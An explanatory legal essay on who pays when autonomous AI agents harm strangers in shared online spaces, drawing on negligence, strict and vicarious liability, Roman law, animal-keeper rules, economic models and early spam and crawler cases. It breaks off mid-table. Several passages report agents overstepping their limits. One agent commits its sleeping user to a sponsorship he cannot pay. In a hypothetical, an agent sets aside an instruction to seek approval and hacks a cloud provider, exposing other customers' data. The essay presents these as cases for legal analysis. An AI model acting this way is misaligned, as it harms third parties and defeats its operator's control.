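# What operators owe third parties when their autonomous AI agents act in shared spaces

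## Operators, third parties and the harms in question

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a code repository. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it its goals and access. Many agents now work in shared spaces, such as code-hosting sites, forums, marketplaces and chat servers, that many people and other agents use and no single operator controls. An agent working there can harm a third party, someone who has no contract with the operator about how the agent behaves. Whether the operator is liable for that harm depends mostly on tort law, the branch of private law that deals with wrongs other than broken contracts. A 2026 overview in Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly on this question, so lawyers reason largely from older cases about people, machines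 and dangerous things.

The legal difficulty starts with how much an agent does between the instruction and the result. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares two requests. Someone who asks a model to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. Someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may do nothing more, while the agent searches several airlines, enters the payment details and completes the booking. OpenClaw, a personal agent program, runs on a schedule, keeps its memory between sessions and sends messages for its user over WhatsApp, Slack and Discord.

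Such an agent soon deals with strangers. Yao retells a *New York Times* report of March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Most of the cost fell on Heyneman, but the people his agent dealt with had been considering an offer that no human had approved.

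### Who stands around an agent

Several businesses usually contribute to what one agent does. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sorts them by what each controls. It draws on a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials. The table adapts the paper's list to shared spaces.

| Actor | What it controls |
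|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, its safety testing and its built-in guardrails |
| Agent software author | The tools the agent can use, and the points at which it must stop for approval |
| Operator | The goal, the instructions, the access and the monitoring |
| Platform | The rules of the shared space, its accounts and its limits on traffic |
| Third party | Its own defences, and the settings of any agent it runs |

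One company can have several of these roles. A developer that runs its own agent is also that agent's operator, and a platform becomes a victim when an agent damages its systems.

The third party may have its own agent, which can answer messages, spend money and pass on bad information. The third party's choices in setting up that agent may then contribute to the harm. The Singapore group asked whether people whose systems agents use should guard against them, for instance with CAPTCHAs. It reached no fixed answer and thought that expectations may change as agents become common. The answer can affect compensation, because a court can reduce the damages of a claimant whose own carelessness contributed to the loss.

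### A buying agent and a $5,000 bill

In an invented case, a shop owner runs an AI agent that buys stock on an online marketplace, and a rival seller runs an agent there that deals with buyers. The shop owner's agent floods the rival's agent with offers. The flood doesn't break any machines or leak any data, but processing all the offers costs the rival $5,000 in computing. The shop owner never asked for a flood of offers and has no contract with the rival about how either agent should behave.

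It is unclear how the rival can find out whose agent sent the offers, whether the shop owner was careless, and whether the rival has to prove carelessness. Perhaps the developer of the buying software should have built in a limit, or the rival should have capped what its own agent could spend. It is also far from obvious that courts would award damages for a computing bill.

### Attribution, liability and duties

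Those questions differ in kind, but discussions of AI agents often conflate them. Attribution means establishing, from evidence, which agent did an act and which operator runs that agent. In a shared space, the only evidence may be an account name, which may not lead to an operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents with no identifiable human owner, for which a search for someone responsible may prove futile.

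Liability concerns who must pay. This has to be a person or a company because, as the overview in Solicitors Journal explains, an AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own property or be sued. California's AB 316, which Yao describes, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a complete defence. But even when the operator is known, the statute leaves open how to divide a loss between the operator and the companies upstream.

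Operators also have duties that apply whether or not anyone sues. Duties of care cover how the operator chooses, instructs and supervises the agent. Duties of disclosure concern whether other people can tell that they are dealing with an agent, and whose it is. Duties of response begin when something goes wrong and somebody complains. An operator can break a disclosure rule without causing anyone financial loss, and an operator who took every sensible precaution may still have to pay if the law imposes liability without fault.

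### What a negligence claim requires

A third party with no contract usually seeks compensation through negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care where they owed it. The claimant has to prove every element of negligence, and these elements are much the same across the common-law world (England and the countries whose law descends from England's).

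- **Duty.** The defendant owed this claimant a duty to take care. Singapore's courts ask whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the two parties stood close enough in law (lawyers say "proximity"), and whether any reason of policy counts against a duty.
- **Breach.** The defendant did less than a reasonable person would have done in that position.
- **Causation.** The breach brought about the harm. The ordinary test is whether the harm would have happened anyway.
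- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises, can prove its amount, and can show that it was not too remote from the breach.

Negligence concerns the operator's own conduct. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, identify two failings that American courts already recognise in people who delegate work. Negligent selection is choosing a helper without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision is failing to watch or control one. Both apply easily to an operator who gives a delicate task to an unsuitable agent, or who starts an agent and never checks on it.

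It is harder to say how much monitoring is reasonable. For an agent sold to the general public, the Singapore group suggested the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user" and worried that constant monitoring would be a heavy burden on such a person. A business that chooses an agent for a particular line of work can expect to be held to a stricter standard.

IMDA's paper applies the elements to a hypothetical case in which a user, Alice, tells her personal agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her details are in a document on a cloud company's servers, which are down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask before any high-impact step, but she is asleep. The agent hacks the cloud company, causing further downtime and exposing other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

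The group agreed that carelessness by Alice or by the companies behind the agent could foreseeably harm others. It doubted that the victims were proximate enough to be owed a duty of care, because a duty to everyone with a file on that server comes close to a duty to the whole world. Causation was also hard to establish. In its written reasoning, the agent mentioned Alice's instruction and set it aside, so a better instruction might have changed nothing, although such reasoning is an unreliable guide to how a model reached its output. The group also considered that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care despite the break-in, in which case nobody is liable in negligence and the victims bear their own losses.

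Opinions differ most on foreseeability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a user cannot foresee all of the hundreds of decisions an agent may make after a single prompt, though the user can foresee the steps that the task plainly requires. Some of the Singapore group answered that courts ask only whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not how it came about. A company with a trading agent may never imagine the agent stealing from other people's accounts, but it can imagine financial loss. Others went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so whoever lets one act freely accepts the risk. That argument is too broad, since it would make almost any harm foreseeable. The distinction between type and manner is sounder. It works best for ordinary harms such as unwanted messages and runaway spending, and is harder to apply when a personal assistant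 breaks into a server.

### Liability without the operator's fault

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable however careful they were. The claimant still has to prove that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm and belongs to a class for which the law imposes such liability. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the rule from that case, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto the land is liable if it escapes, even if he took care. Some of the Singapore group thought this a useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, while others objected to treating agents as dangerous things. The other familiar class is defective products, but those claims are usually made against the manufacturer, and pure software may not count as a product.

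Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. An employer, for example, pays for harm caused by an employee's careless driving on the job, under a rule with a long history in the law of master and servant. Liability still requires that someone did wrong, though not necessarily the person who pays.

That requirement causes a problem when the helper is a machine. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms in English law. As Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises it, an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what the system itself does. An employer can still be liable when an employee misuses an AI system.

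Under American law, a person who authorises a human agent to act for them (the principal) is liable for wrongs the agent commits within that authority. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Gabison and Xian assume for their analysis that the principal has enough control for vicarious liability to apply. An English court could not follow either approach without a new rule.

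### Why the operator's contracts do not bind the victim

Operators and developers usually allocate risk between themselves by contract. The supplier of Alice's agent states in its terms that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. That clause may determine whether Alice or the supplier bears a loss, subject to laws that limit unfair terms.

The cloud company never agreed to the terms Alice accepted. Under the doctrine of privity, a contract ordinarily binds only its parties, and only they can enforce it. The supplier therefore cannot treat Alice's acceptance as the cloud company's consent to take the risk. Privity also works against the cloud company as the victim, because even if the supplier had promised Alice that the agent would never touch a system without permission, the cloud company could not ordinarily sue on that promise.

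A developer and an operator can still agree that one will repay the other after a third party wins damages. That agreement determines who finally bears the loss, but it doesn't change the third party's claim. Contracts can affect the claim indirectly, because Singapore's courts consider the agreements surrounding the parties when they decide whether a duty of care exists.

### Purely financial loss

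A third party can show carelessness and causation and still recover nothing if it lost only money. Courts call this pure economic loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury to a person, a reputation or physical property. The English case of *Spartan Steel* (1972) shows how narrow the distinction can be. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable, leaving a steel factory without electricity for 15 hours. The Court of Appeal allowed the factory to recover for the metal that spoiled in its furnaces and for the profit on that metal, but not for the profit on metal it would have melted had the power stayed on.

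*Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019) explains the reasons for the rule most fully. The leak, near Los Angeles, began in 2015, lasted four months and drove about 15,000 people from their homes. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company for lost income alone. Cuéllar, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, rejected the claims. Financial harm spreads from shops to their suppliers and staff, and the court found no principled way to limit who could recover. It could not explain, for example, why a business 4.9 miles from the leak should recover and one 5.1 miles away should not. Insurance was another reason to reject the claims, because a shop can estimate and insure its own possible losses, whereas an insurer can hardly price a company's liability to an unknown number of strangers.

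The trial judge had taken the opposite view, reasoning that companies which escape part of the cost of their accidents will spend too little on preventing them. The argument is serious, and Cuéllar acknowledged that liability can give people a reason to take care, but few courts have let that argument prevail. New Jersey's highest court did so in 1985, when it allowed an airline to sue over a railway fire that had closed its terminal for twelve hours. The court reasoned that the airline belonged to an identifiable group whose losses the railway had particular reason to expect. California's main exception is narrower, covering people whom a transaction was meant to benefit, such as the woman who lost her inheritance because a notary botched the will.

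This law applies unevenly to shared online spaces. An agent that knocked a marketplace offline for a day would resemble the gas leak, with losses spreading outward from every seller. When an agent runs up one person's costs, the victim and the sum are known, so endless claims are less of a concern. But that victim was never the intended beneficiary of any transaction, so California's exception would be of little use. Cuéllar left open in a footnote whether the problem of drawing lines persists or fades in cyberspace. The rival's $5,000 bill also raises the prior question of whether using up someone's computing capacity counts as harm to their property.

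## Answering for servants, slaves and animals

If a court accepts the rival seller's $5,000 computing bill as a compensable loss, it must then decide whether the shop owner is liable for what the AI agent did. Roman owners were liable for harm done by their slaves and livestock, as modern employers are for harm done by their employees. Proposals about AI agents borrow from all of these rules, which differ in how much the person in charge can lose and in whether liability depends on that person's own conduct.

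### Paying for a slave or handing him over

When a Roman slave stole or damaged something, the victim could bring a noxal action against the owner, who had to pay the usual damages for the wrong or hand the slave over to the victim. *The Slave as Man* (2010), a chapter in the reissue of W. W. Buckland's treatise on Roman slavery, traces this choice to private vengeance. Victims at first agreed to take money instead of revenge, and later became entitled to it unless the owner surrendered the slave.

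An owner was liable for a slave's wrongdoing even without being at fault, but could surrender the slave instead of paying damages. The owner therefore never had to lose more than the slave was worth, and a victim with a larger loss bore the difference. Fathers could once surrender their children in the same way, but by 533, when Justinian issued his textbook, the *Institutes*, the rule applied only to slaves. Book IV explains that a father would suffer more than the son he gave up, and that decency forbade giving up a daughter. Surrendering an AI agent would mean little, since the operator can usually install another copy.

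Roman law treated a slave's debts separately, and the owner's liability for them depended on how he had put the slave to work. The jurist Gaius set out the rules in his second-century *Fourth Commentary*. An owner who had ordered a transaction owed the whole debt, because the other side had relied on the owner's credit and not the slave's. An owner who had put the slave in charge of a ship or a shop also owed the full amount of any debts from that business.

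Many slaves traded with a *peculium*, a fund that the owner let them manage. If the slave made a deal without the owner's consent, the creditor could claim only up to the value of the fund, plus anything the slave had spent for the owner's benefit. An owner who knew the slave was trading with the fund had to share the business's assets with the other creditors in proportion to their claims. An operator who gives an agent a $1,000 prepaid card sets a similar limit in practice, but the balance does not cap what a court may award to a stranger.

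### Animals, wild and tame

Roman owners had the same choice between payment and surrender when an animal caused damage. This rule came from the Twelve Tables, Rome's law code of the fifth century BC, and covered cases such as a kicking horse or a goring bull. The victim did not have to show that anyone had done wrong. *Book IV* explains that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks reason. The victim sued the animal's current owner, even if someone else had owned it when it caused the damage. The claim ended if the animal died before the suit was under way.

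This action covered only behaviour contrary to an animal's nature, which left out the most dangerous animals. If a bear escaped and did damage, the victim could not sue its former owner, because ownership ended when the bear escaped. The aediles, the magistrates in charge of streets and markets, partly filled the gap with an edict that forbade anyone to keep dogs, boars, bears or lions near a public road. An owner who disobeyed had to pay whatever the judge thought fair for an injury to a free person, and double damages for any other harm. The public road is the closest Roman counterpart to a shared space, and the edict did not let owners there surrender the animal instead of paying.

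Under the common law, the keeper of a lion or a bear is strictly liable for the harm it does, because everyone knows that such animals are dangerous. The keeper of a dog or a horse is strictly liable only after learning that this particular animal has a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind, knowledge that lawyers call *scienter*. In *May v Burdett* (1846), in which a monkey bit a woman, the English court held that she did not have to prove that its keeper had guarded it carelessly, because the wrong lay in keeping an animal that he knew to bite. England's Animals Act 1971 still distinguishes dangerous species from other animals and still requires knowledge for the others.

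A dog's first bite often gives its owner the necessary knowledge that it is dangerous, so the first victim may have to prove negligence when the second does not. Records of earlier incidents and complaints can therefore decide a case.

### Employers and the scope of employment

An employer can choose, train and supervise an employee well and still have to pay for the employee's wrongs. American courts often take this rule from the *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of case law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it, as the Arizona Supreme Court did for this rule in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012).

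Under section 7.07, a helper, paid or not, counts as an employee if the principal directs or has the right to direct how the helper does the work. The employer is liable for torts that the employee commits within the scope of employment, which covers assigned work and any other course of conduct under the employer's control.

English courts apply a two-stage test, which Lord Burrows restated in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (UK Supreme Court, 2023). First, the wrongdoer must be the defendant's employee or in a relationship with the defendant akin to employment. Second, the wrong must be so closely connected with what the wrongdoer had authority to do that a court can fairly treat it as done in the course of that work.

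The case concerned an elder who had raped a member of his congregation at his home. His role was close enough to employment for liability to be possible, but the court found that he had abused a friendship rather than his position as an elder, so the organisation was not liable. The court added that the organisation's greater ability to pay did not justify extending the rule.

Judges have admitted that the doctrine has little theory behind it. In 1965 Lord Pearce attributed it to "social convenience and rough justice", and *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (1COR Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2023) calls that description still apt. The best reason offered since then is that an employer that gains from the work of someone integrated into its organisation should also bear the risk of wrongs committed in the course of that work. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* bases a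 general account of agency on a similar idea, that people should not escape the consequences of their choices by acting through others.

### When an employee departs from the job

Employees sometimes cause harm that their job made possible but that was not part of their work. Under section 7.07, an act falls outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An employee who does the work badly, or breaks a rule to get it done, is still serving the employer.

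The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain, resented a disciplinary warning. The company assigned him to send its entire workforce's payroll data to the external auditors. He kept a copy, put it on a public file-sharing site and sent it anonymously to three newspapers.

Two lower courts held the company liable to the employees whose data Skelton had published. The Supreme Court reversed them, because his job had given him only the opportunity to publish the data and he was pursuing a personal vendetta. A note by the barristers' chambers 5RB connects the decision to an older distinction between employees who further the employer's business, "however misguidedly", and those on a "frolic" of their own.

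Disobedience alone does not amount to a frolic. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for The Bahamas, dealt with a much graver abuse in *The Estate of Claudia Edwards Bethel v Attorney General of The Bahamas* (Burrows and Yip, 2026). A senior immigration officer took a woman out of a detention centre, supposedly to check her address, and raped her at his home. He had misled his superior about who would accompany them and had broken protocol. The trial judge thought he had abandoned his post, but Burrows and Yip held his employers liable because he had purported throughout to be using his official power to detain her.

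They also rejected the argument that the breach of protocol freed the employers from liability, because employers would then write protocols to avoid it. By the same reasoning, if the rule applied to AI agents at all, an operator could not escape liability just by having told an agent to behave.

American courts generally treat sexual assault as outside the scope of employment, largely because the employee was not trying to serve the employer. A court that gives motive this much weight could well reach the opposite result on facts like Bethel's. Critics have objected to the doctrine's basis in agency law for more than a century.

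In the marketplace example, a human buyer who sent the flood of offers to get a better price would be serving the shop, and a rule against the tactic would probably not protect the shop owner. A buyer who sent them to settle a private score would be closer to Skelton. In either case, the rival would have to show that the flood was a tort, since an employer answers only for wrongs. The distinction between the two buyers also depends on the helper having purposes of its own, which is doubtful when the helper is software.

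### Hiring another business

A person who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs. In *Quarman v Burnett* (1840), Baron Parke thought it would go much too far to hold people liable for any injury done while someone carries out a contract for their benefit. Under that rule, a customer who asked a shop to deliver a purchase might have to pay for an injury the shopman carelessly caused in the street.

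The exception still leaves some victims with nothing. In *Stephanus Bernardus Burger v Risk Solutions BG Limited & Anor* (Newey, 2026), two door supervisors outside a pub restrained a customer so violently that they dislocated his hip. They worked for a security company, Risk Solutions, whose contract with the pub's operator, J D Wetherspoon, made it responsible for directing and controlling them. It also promised to carry insurance and reimburse Wetherspoon for any vicarious liability. By the time of the trial, Risk Solutions had been dissolved and had no valid insurance.

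The trial judge ordered Wetherspoon to pay £69,775.50. The guards had worked at the pub for years, and the head doorman in practice reported to its duty manager. The High Court reversed the trial judge's decision, and Lord Justice Newey agreed in the Court of Appeal. He held that the trial judge should first have asked whether Risk Solutions was a true independent contractor, which it plainly was. It ran its own business, stood to make its own profit or loss, and could serve other clients. The importance of security to the pub made no difference. Lord Justice Bean agreed with regret, noting that Burger "gets nothing".

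Burger sought permission to appeal, but the UK Supreme Court refused it on 28 September because he had raised no arguable point of law (*Burger v Risk Solutions BG Limited and another*, 2026).

Whether someone is a contractor depends on the details of the relationship. In *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (UK Supreme Court, 2020), people accused a doctor of sexually assaulting them during medical examinations that the bank required before employing them. The bank arranged the appointments and supplied the forms. But the doctor charged a fee for each report, could refuse work and had other patients and clients, so the court held that the bank was not vicariously liable.

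Newey did leave room for cases in which control has in substance passed to the hirer. His example was *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006), in which a security firm supplied and paid a nightclub's doormen. The club's manager gave them orders, the club decided which customers to admit, and the doormen wore its uniform. The club was liable when one of them assaulted someone.

English law also recognises a few non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge by hiring someone competent. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), a school authority owed such a duty to a pupil who suffered a brain injury during a swimming lesson run by contractors. These duties depend on a special relationship with the victim, such as a school's with its pupils, which strangers in a marketplace do not have.

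### Careless choice and careless supervision

A hirer who is not vicariously liable may still be liable for negligent selection or supervision. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* explains that the victim must then prove that the employer, and not just the employee, was negligent.

An Arizona court adopted a useful list of such failings in 1981 from an earlier edition of the Restatement. *Negligent Hiring, Retention or Supervision* (2011), a guide to Arizona law, reproduces it. People who conduct an activity through others can be liable for:

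- giving improper or ambiguous orders, or failing to make proper rules;
- using "improper persons or instrumentalities" in work that puts others at risk;
- supervising the activity carelessly;
- allowing, or failing to prevent, wrongs by people who are on their premises or are using things under their control.

The word "instrumentalities" covers tools as well as people. A claim based on that word would not require treating an AI agent as an employee, so this is one of the easier old rules to apply to an operator.

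The employer's knowledge is usually the hardest thing to prove. A victim who claims careless supervision generally has to show that the employer knew, or should have known, before the harm occurred that the employee was unfit. A victim who claims careless hiring has to show that a proper check would have uncovered the problem and kept the person out of the job.

A contractor's client can also face this kind of claim. In *Alonzo v. Menholt* (Minnesota Supreme Court), Menholt Farms hired another farm business, Braaten Farms, for its sugar beet harvest. One of the drivers had a suspended licence, drink-driving convictions and recent speeding tickets. After a crash, the injured man and his wife sued Menholt Farms for choosing its contractor carelessly. Menholt had not checked the driver's record, and said it would not have wanted him transporting its beets had it known. The trial court concluded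 that Minnesota law recognises a claim for negligent selection of an independent contractor. A hirer can therefore be liable despite the contractor exception, but the victim has to prove the hirer's own fault.

### Control, knowledge and money

Each rule made sense on certain assumptions about who could control the helper, who knew of the danger and who could pay.

| Rule | Control | Knowledge of the danger | Ability to pay |
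|---|---|---|---|
| Noxal liability | The owner had legal power over the slave | The owner could be liable without it | The slave's value capped the loss |
| Liability for dangerous animals | The keeper can confine the animal or not keep it | The keeper knows the species, or this animal's habits | The keeper owes the full loss |
| Employer's liability | The employer can direct the work | The employer need not know of the wrong | The employer is probably richer than the employee, or insured |
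| Contractor exception | The contractor runs its own business | The contractor knows its own trade | The contractor can pay, or has insurance |
| Negligent selection and supervision | The hirer can choose, instruct and stop the helper | The hirer knew, or a reasonable check would have shown | The hirer owes the full loss |

American and English law define control differently. The American definition of an employee requires a right to control the manner and means of the work. In a 2016 case that Newey quotes, Lord Reed said that control in England depends on whether the defendant can direct what the wrongdoer does, not how. An operator who sets an agent's goals but not its steps could more easily meet this much lower English standard.

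Some control is still necessary, as *X v Lord Advocate* (UK Supreme Court, 2025) shows. A lawyer alleged that a sheriff, a Scottish judge, had assaulted her. The Scottish Government ultimately funds sheriffs' salaries, but it cannot tell them what to decide or how to decide it. The court held that this relationship was not akin to employment, mainly because of judicial independence but also because of the lack of control. The case is therefore a weak guide to ordinary businesses.

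An employer's ability to pay helps to explain why employers' liability exists, but it does not determine who is liable in a particular case. When Lord Phillips listed the policy reasons for the rule in 2012, he began with the employer's greater means and likely insurance. He added that the employee acts on the employer's behalf, usually as part of its business and to some degree under its control, and that the employer created the risk by giving the employee the work. But Lord Reed later gave the employer's wealth little independent weight, and the court in the Jehovah's Witnesses case refused to treat it as a reason to extend liability. Burger's claim failed even though the only company left to sue could easily have paid.

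### Care and activity in the marketplace

Economists judge liability rules mainly by how they affect what people do before any harm happens. The standard comparison, Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), separates how carefully people do something from how often they do it, which Shavell called their level of activity. Negligence and strict liability can produce the same care but very different amounts of activity.

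Invented figures for the marketplace example show why. Each task the buying agent performs is worth $2.50 to the shop owner. If nobody checks the agent's plan, there is a 0.1% chance that it floods the rival and causes $5,000 of harm. A check costs $2 per task and cuts the chance to 0.02%. The expected harm (probability times loss) is $5 without the check and $1 with it. The next table counts the shop owner's gains and the rival's losses equally.

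| Choice | Value of task | Cost of check | Expected harm | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run without a check | $2.50 | $0 | $5.00 | −$2.50 |
| Run with a check | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 | −$0.50 |
| Do not run | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The check is worth making if the task is going to run, because it costs $2 and prevents $4 of expected harm. A court that weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, as the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, would call it careless to skip the check. But the task loses money overall even with the check, so the best choice is not to run it.

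The shop owner's choice will depend on what the law makes them pay. The figures below are the owner's expected gain or loss per task, assuming that courts make no mistakes and victims always sue.

| Rule | Run without a check | Run with a check | Do not run | The owner's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $2.50 | $0.50 | $0 | Run without a check |
| Negligence | −$2.50 | $0.50 | $0 | Run with a check |
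| Strict liability | −$2.50 | −$0.50 | $0 | Do not run |

Under a negligence rule, the owner makes the check because an owner who skips it must pay for the harm. An owner who has checked owes nothing if the agent misbehaves anyway, so the rival bears the remaining $1 of expected harm. The owner still gains 50 cents from the task, but the two of them together lose 50 cents. Over 10,000 tasks, the owner would gain $5,000, and sellers on the marketplace would expect two floods costing $10,000 in total.

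Strict liability makes the owner pay that last dollar as well. The task then has a negative value to the owner, who stops running it. Negligence could have the same effect only if courts held that running the task at all was careless. Judges seldom go that far, and to do so they would need to know what each task was worth to the operator.

If courts refuse to award compensation for a computing bill because the loss is purely financial, the first line of the table applies. The owner then has no legal reason to make the check.

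The case for strict liability weakens when the victim can prevent the harm more cheaply. Suppose the rival could cap its own agent's spending for 20 cents per task, which would limit the damage from a flood to $1,000. An unchecked task would then cause $1 of expected harm, and the two businesses together would come out $1.30 ahead. It would be best for the rival to set the cap and the shop owner to skip the check. But a rival who expected full compensation for any flood would have little reason to set the cap. Reducing damages for careless victims would give the rival a reason to set it, though courts would then have to decide what a careful victim would have done.

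### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

All of these results assume that the operator can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) deals with defendants who cannot. A defendant is judgment-proof when a court's award would exceed what the victim could collect. Such a defendant treats a large possible loss as if it were no larger than the assets at stake.

Suppose the shop owner has only $1,000. Under strict liability, running a task unchecked carries a 0.1% chance of losing that $1,000, an expected cost of $1, which leaves the owner $1.50 of the task's value. The check lowers the expected cost to 20 cents but itself costs $2, which leaves 30 cents. The owner therefore runs the task without the check, as they would with no liability at all, and the owner and the rival together lose $2.50 per task on average. Negligence leads to the same choice, because the owner would keep 50 cents with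 the check and $1.50 without it.

Strict liability stops the task only if the owner has more than $2,500 to lose, while a negligence rule gets the owner to make the check if they have more than $2,000. Negligence works better between those amounts. An owner with $2,250 would make the check to escape liability for negligence, but would run the task unchecked under strict liability. Strict liability is therefore a poor choice on its own for operators with few assets, which is why proposals often combine it with compulsory insurance.

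An operator who is hard to trace can have as little incentive to check a task as one who has little money. If victims can trace the operator of a harmful agent only one time in five, a shop owner with ample funds also faces an expected cost of $1 for an unchecked task and 20 cents for a checked one, and so again skips the check.

Alan Sykes's *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) analyses employers' liability, which is one way to deal with wrongdoers who cannot pay. If employees could pay for the harm they cause, it would matter less whom the law made liable, because employees who bore the risk would demand higher wages and employers who bore it would pay lower ones. But most employees cannot pay for a serious accident. Making the employer liable then gives someone with more to lose a reason to supervise the work, and to do less of it if it is too dangerous. The benefit is smaller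 when the employer cannot see how carefully employees work, and employees may take less care if the employer shields them from every claim.

A human buyer with $1,000 in savings would skip the $2 check if no one else were liable. A solvent shop owner who was liable for the buyer's negligence would insist on the check. But the owner is liable only for the buyer's wrongs, so the task would continue once the buyer had made the check, at a net loss of 50 cents. Employers' liability addresses the buyer's inability to pay full damages but, like negligence liability, does not prevent excessive activity.

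The contractor exception can again leave the liable party unable to pay for the full loss. Suppose an outside firm runs the buying agent for the shop owner, and the firm alone is strictly liable. A firm with ample assets must charge at least $3 per task to cover the check and the remaining risk. The task is worth only $2.50, so the shop owner would not hire that firm. A firm with $1,000 in assets can skip the check and break even at $1. The shop owner could then pay as little as $1 per task, but the rival could collect at most $1,000 of a $5,000 loss.

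Hirers can guard against this by asking contractors for proof of insurance. Wetherspoon's contract required Risk Solutions to supply a certificate every year. That did not help Burger, because no valid policy covered his claim and the law did not require Wetherspoon to cover the shortfall.

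## Spam and the first web robots, 1996 to 2003

In the 1990s, after people began directing automated programs at other people's computers, American courts had to decide whether flooding a stranger's computer was a wrong at all. The rules about servants do not settle that question. The courts used trespass to chattels, the wrong of interfering with another person's movable property. Californian lawyers used it so rarely that a leading summary of the state's law did not mention it.

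### The brothers with a dialling program

The victim in *Thrifty-Tel, Inc. v. Bezenek* (California Court of Appeal, 1996) was a small long-distance telephone company. Callers needed a confidential access code and a six-digit authorisation code to use its network. In November 1991 two teenage brothers, Ryan and Gerry Bezenek, and some friends got in with an access code that one of the friends knew, then tried to guess an authorisation code by hand, making about 160 attempts in three days. In February 1992 Ryan found software that could try codes automatically. It ran for six to seven hours and made more than 1,300 calls, and some customers could not get a line.

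The company sued the parents, who were liable under a California statute for their children's wilful wrongs. The trial judge awarded $33,720, based on the company's own list of charges for unauthorised use, and nearly $14,000 in legal fees. The appeal court agreed that the brothers had committed a trespass, because they had intentionally interfered with the company's equipment and caused harm. It considered electronic signals tangible enough to support a trespass claim.

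The court ordered a new trial on the amount of damages because a price list did not prove an actual loss. It also ruled out any compensation for the February calls, which were automated and had probably done most of the damage, because the company had traced the first calls to the Bezeneks' home by late November but never phoned or wrote to them. The father testified, without contradiction, that he would have stopped his sons at once. A third party who knows who runs a harmful program therefore has good reason to complain early.

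### Bulk email to CompuServe's subscribers

Cyber Promotions, a company headed by Sanford Wallace, emailed advertisements to hundreds of thousands of people at a time, many of them subscribers to CompuServe, a large online service. Around October 1995 CompuServe told Wallace to stop using its equipment, and it later installed filters. Cyber Promotions got past the filters by falsifying the sender's address and disguising its servers.

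In *CompuServe Incorporated vs. Cyber Promotions, Inc* (U.S. District Court, S.D. Ohio, 1997), Judge James Graham recognised two kinds of harm. The mailings used disk space and processing power that CompuServe needed for its subscribers. The forged addresses added to the load, because CompuServe's computers kept trying to return undeliverable messages to addresses that did not exist. CompuServe also lost goodwill. Its subscribers paid for their time online, so they paid to read and delete the advertisements, and many closed their accounts. The company received about 9,970 complaints about junk email in November 1996, compared with about 200 the year before.

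Cyber Promotions argued that CompuServe had agreed to receive its advertisements by connecting to the internet. Judge Graham accepted that CompuServe had tacitly invited email, but held that it could withdraw the invitation, as a shop can tell a customer to leave. He thought it "crucial" that the sender knew he was trespassing. He doubted that a policy posted online would have been enough warning, but Wallace knew that CompuServe objected. CompuServe had also tried reasonable technical defences, which Graham said owners should do before they sue. He granted a preliminary injunction that barred Cyber Promotions, until trial, from sending unsolicited advertisements to any CompuServe address.

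### One crawler and its imitators

Bidder's Edge ran a website that let buyers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. Its web robot, a program that visits and copies pages automatically, built a database in which about 69% of the items came from eBay. The two companies tried to agree on a licence, but eBay wanted the robot to search its site only when a user ran a search, while Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the whole site repeatedly. Bidder's Edge stopped crawling when eBay asked it to, but resumed in November 1999 after learning that its competitors were listing eBay's auctions. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge evaded the blocks by sending its requests through other organisations' servers.

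The robot made about 100,000 requests a day, but eBay was a very large site. In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 2000), the companies gave different figures for the load in late 1999:

| Measure | eBay's figure | Bidder's Edge's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests eBay received | Up to 1.53% | No more than 1.11% |
| Share of data eBay transferred | Up to 1.10% | No more than 0.70% |

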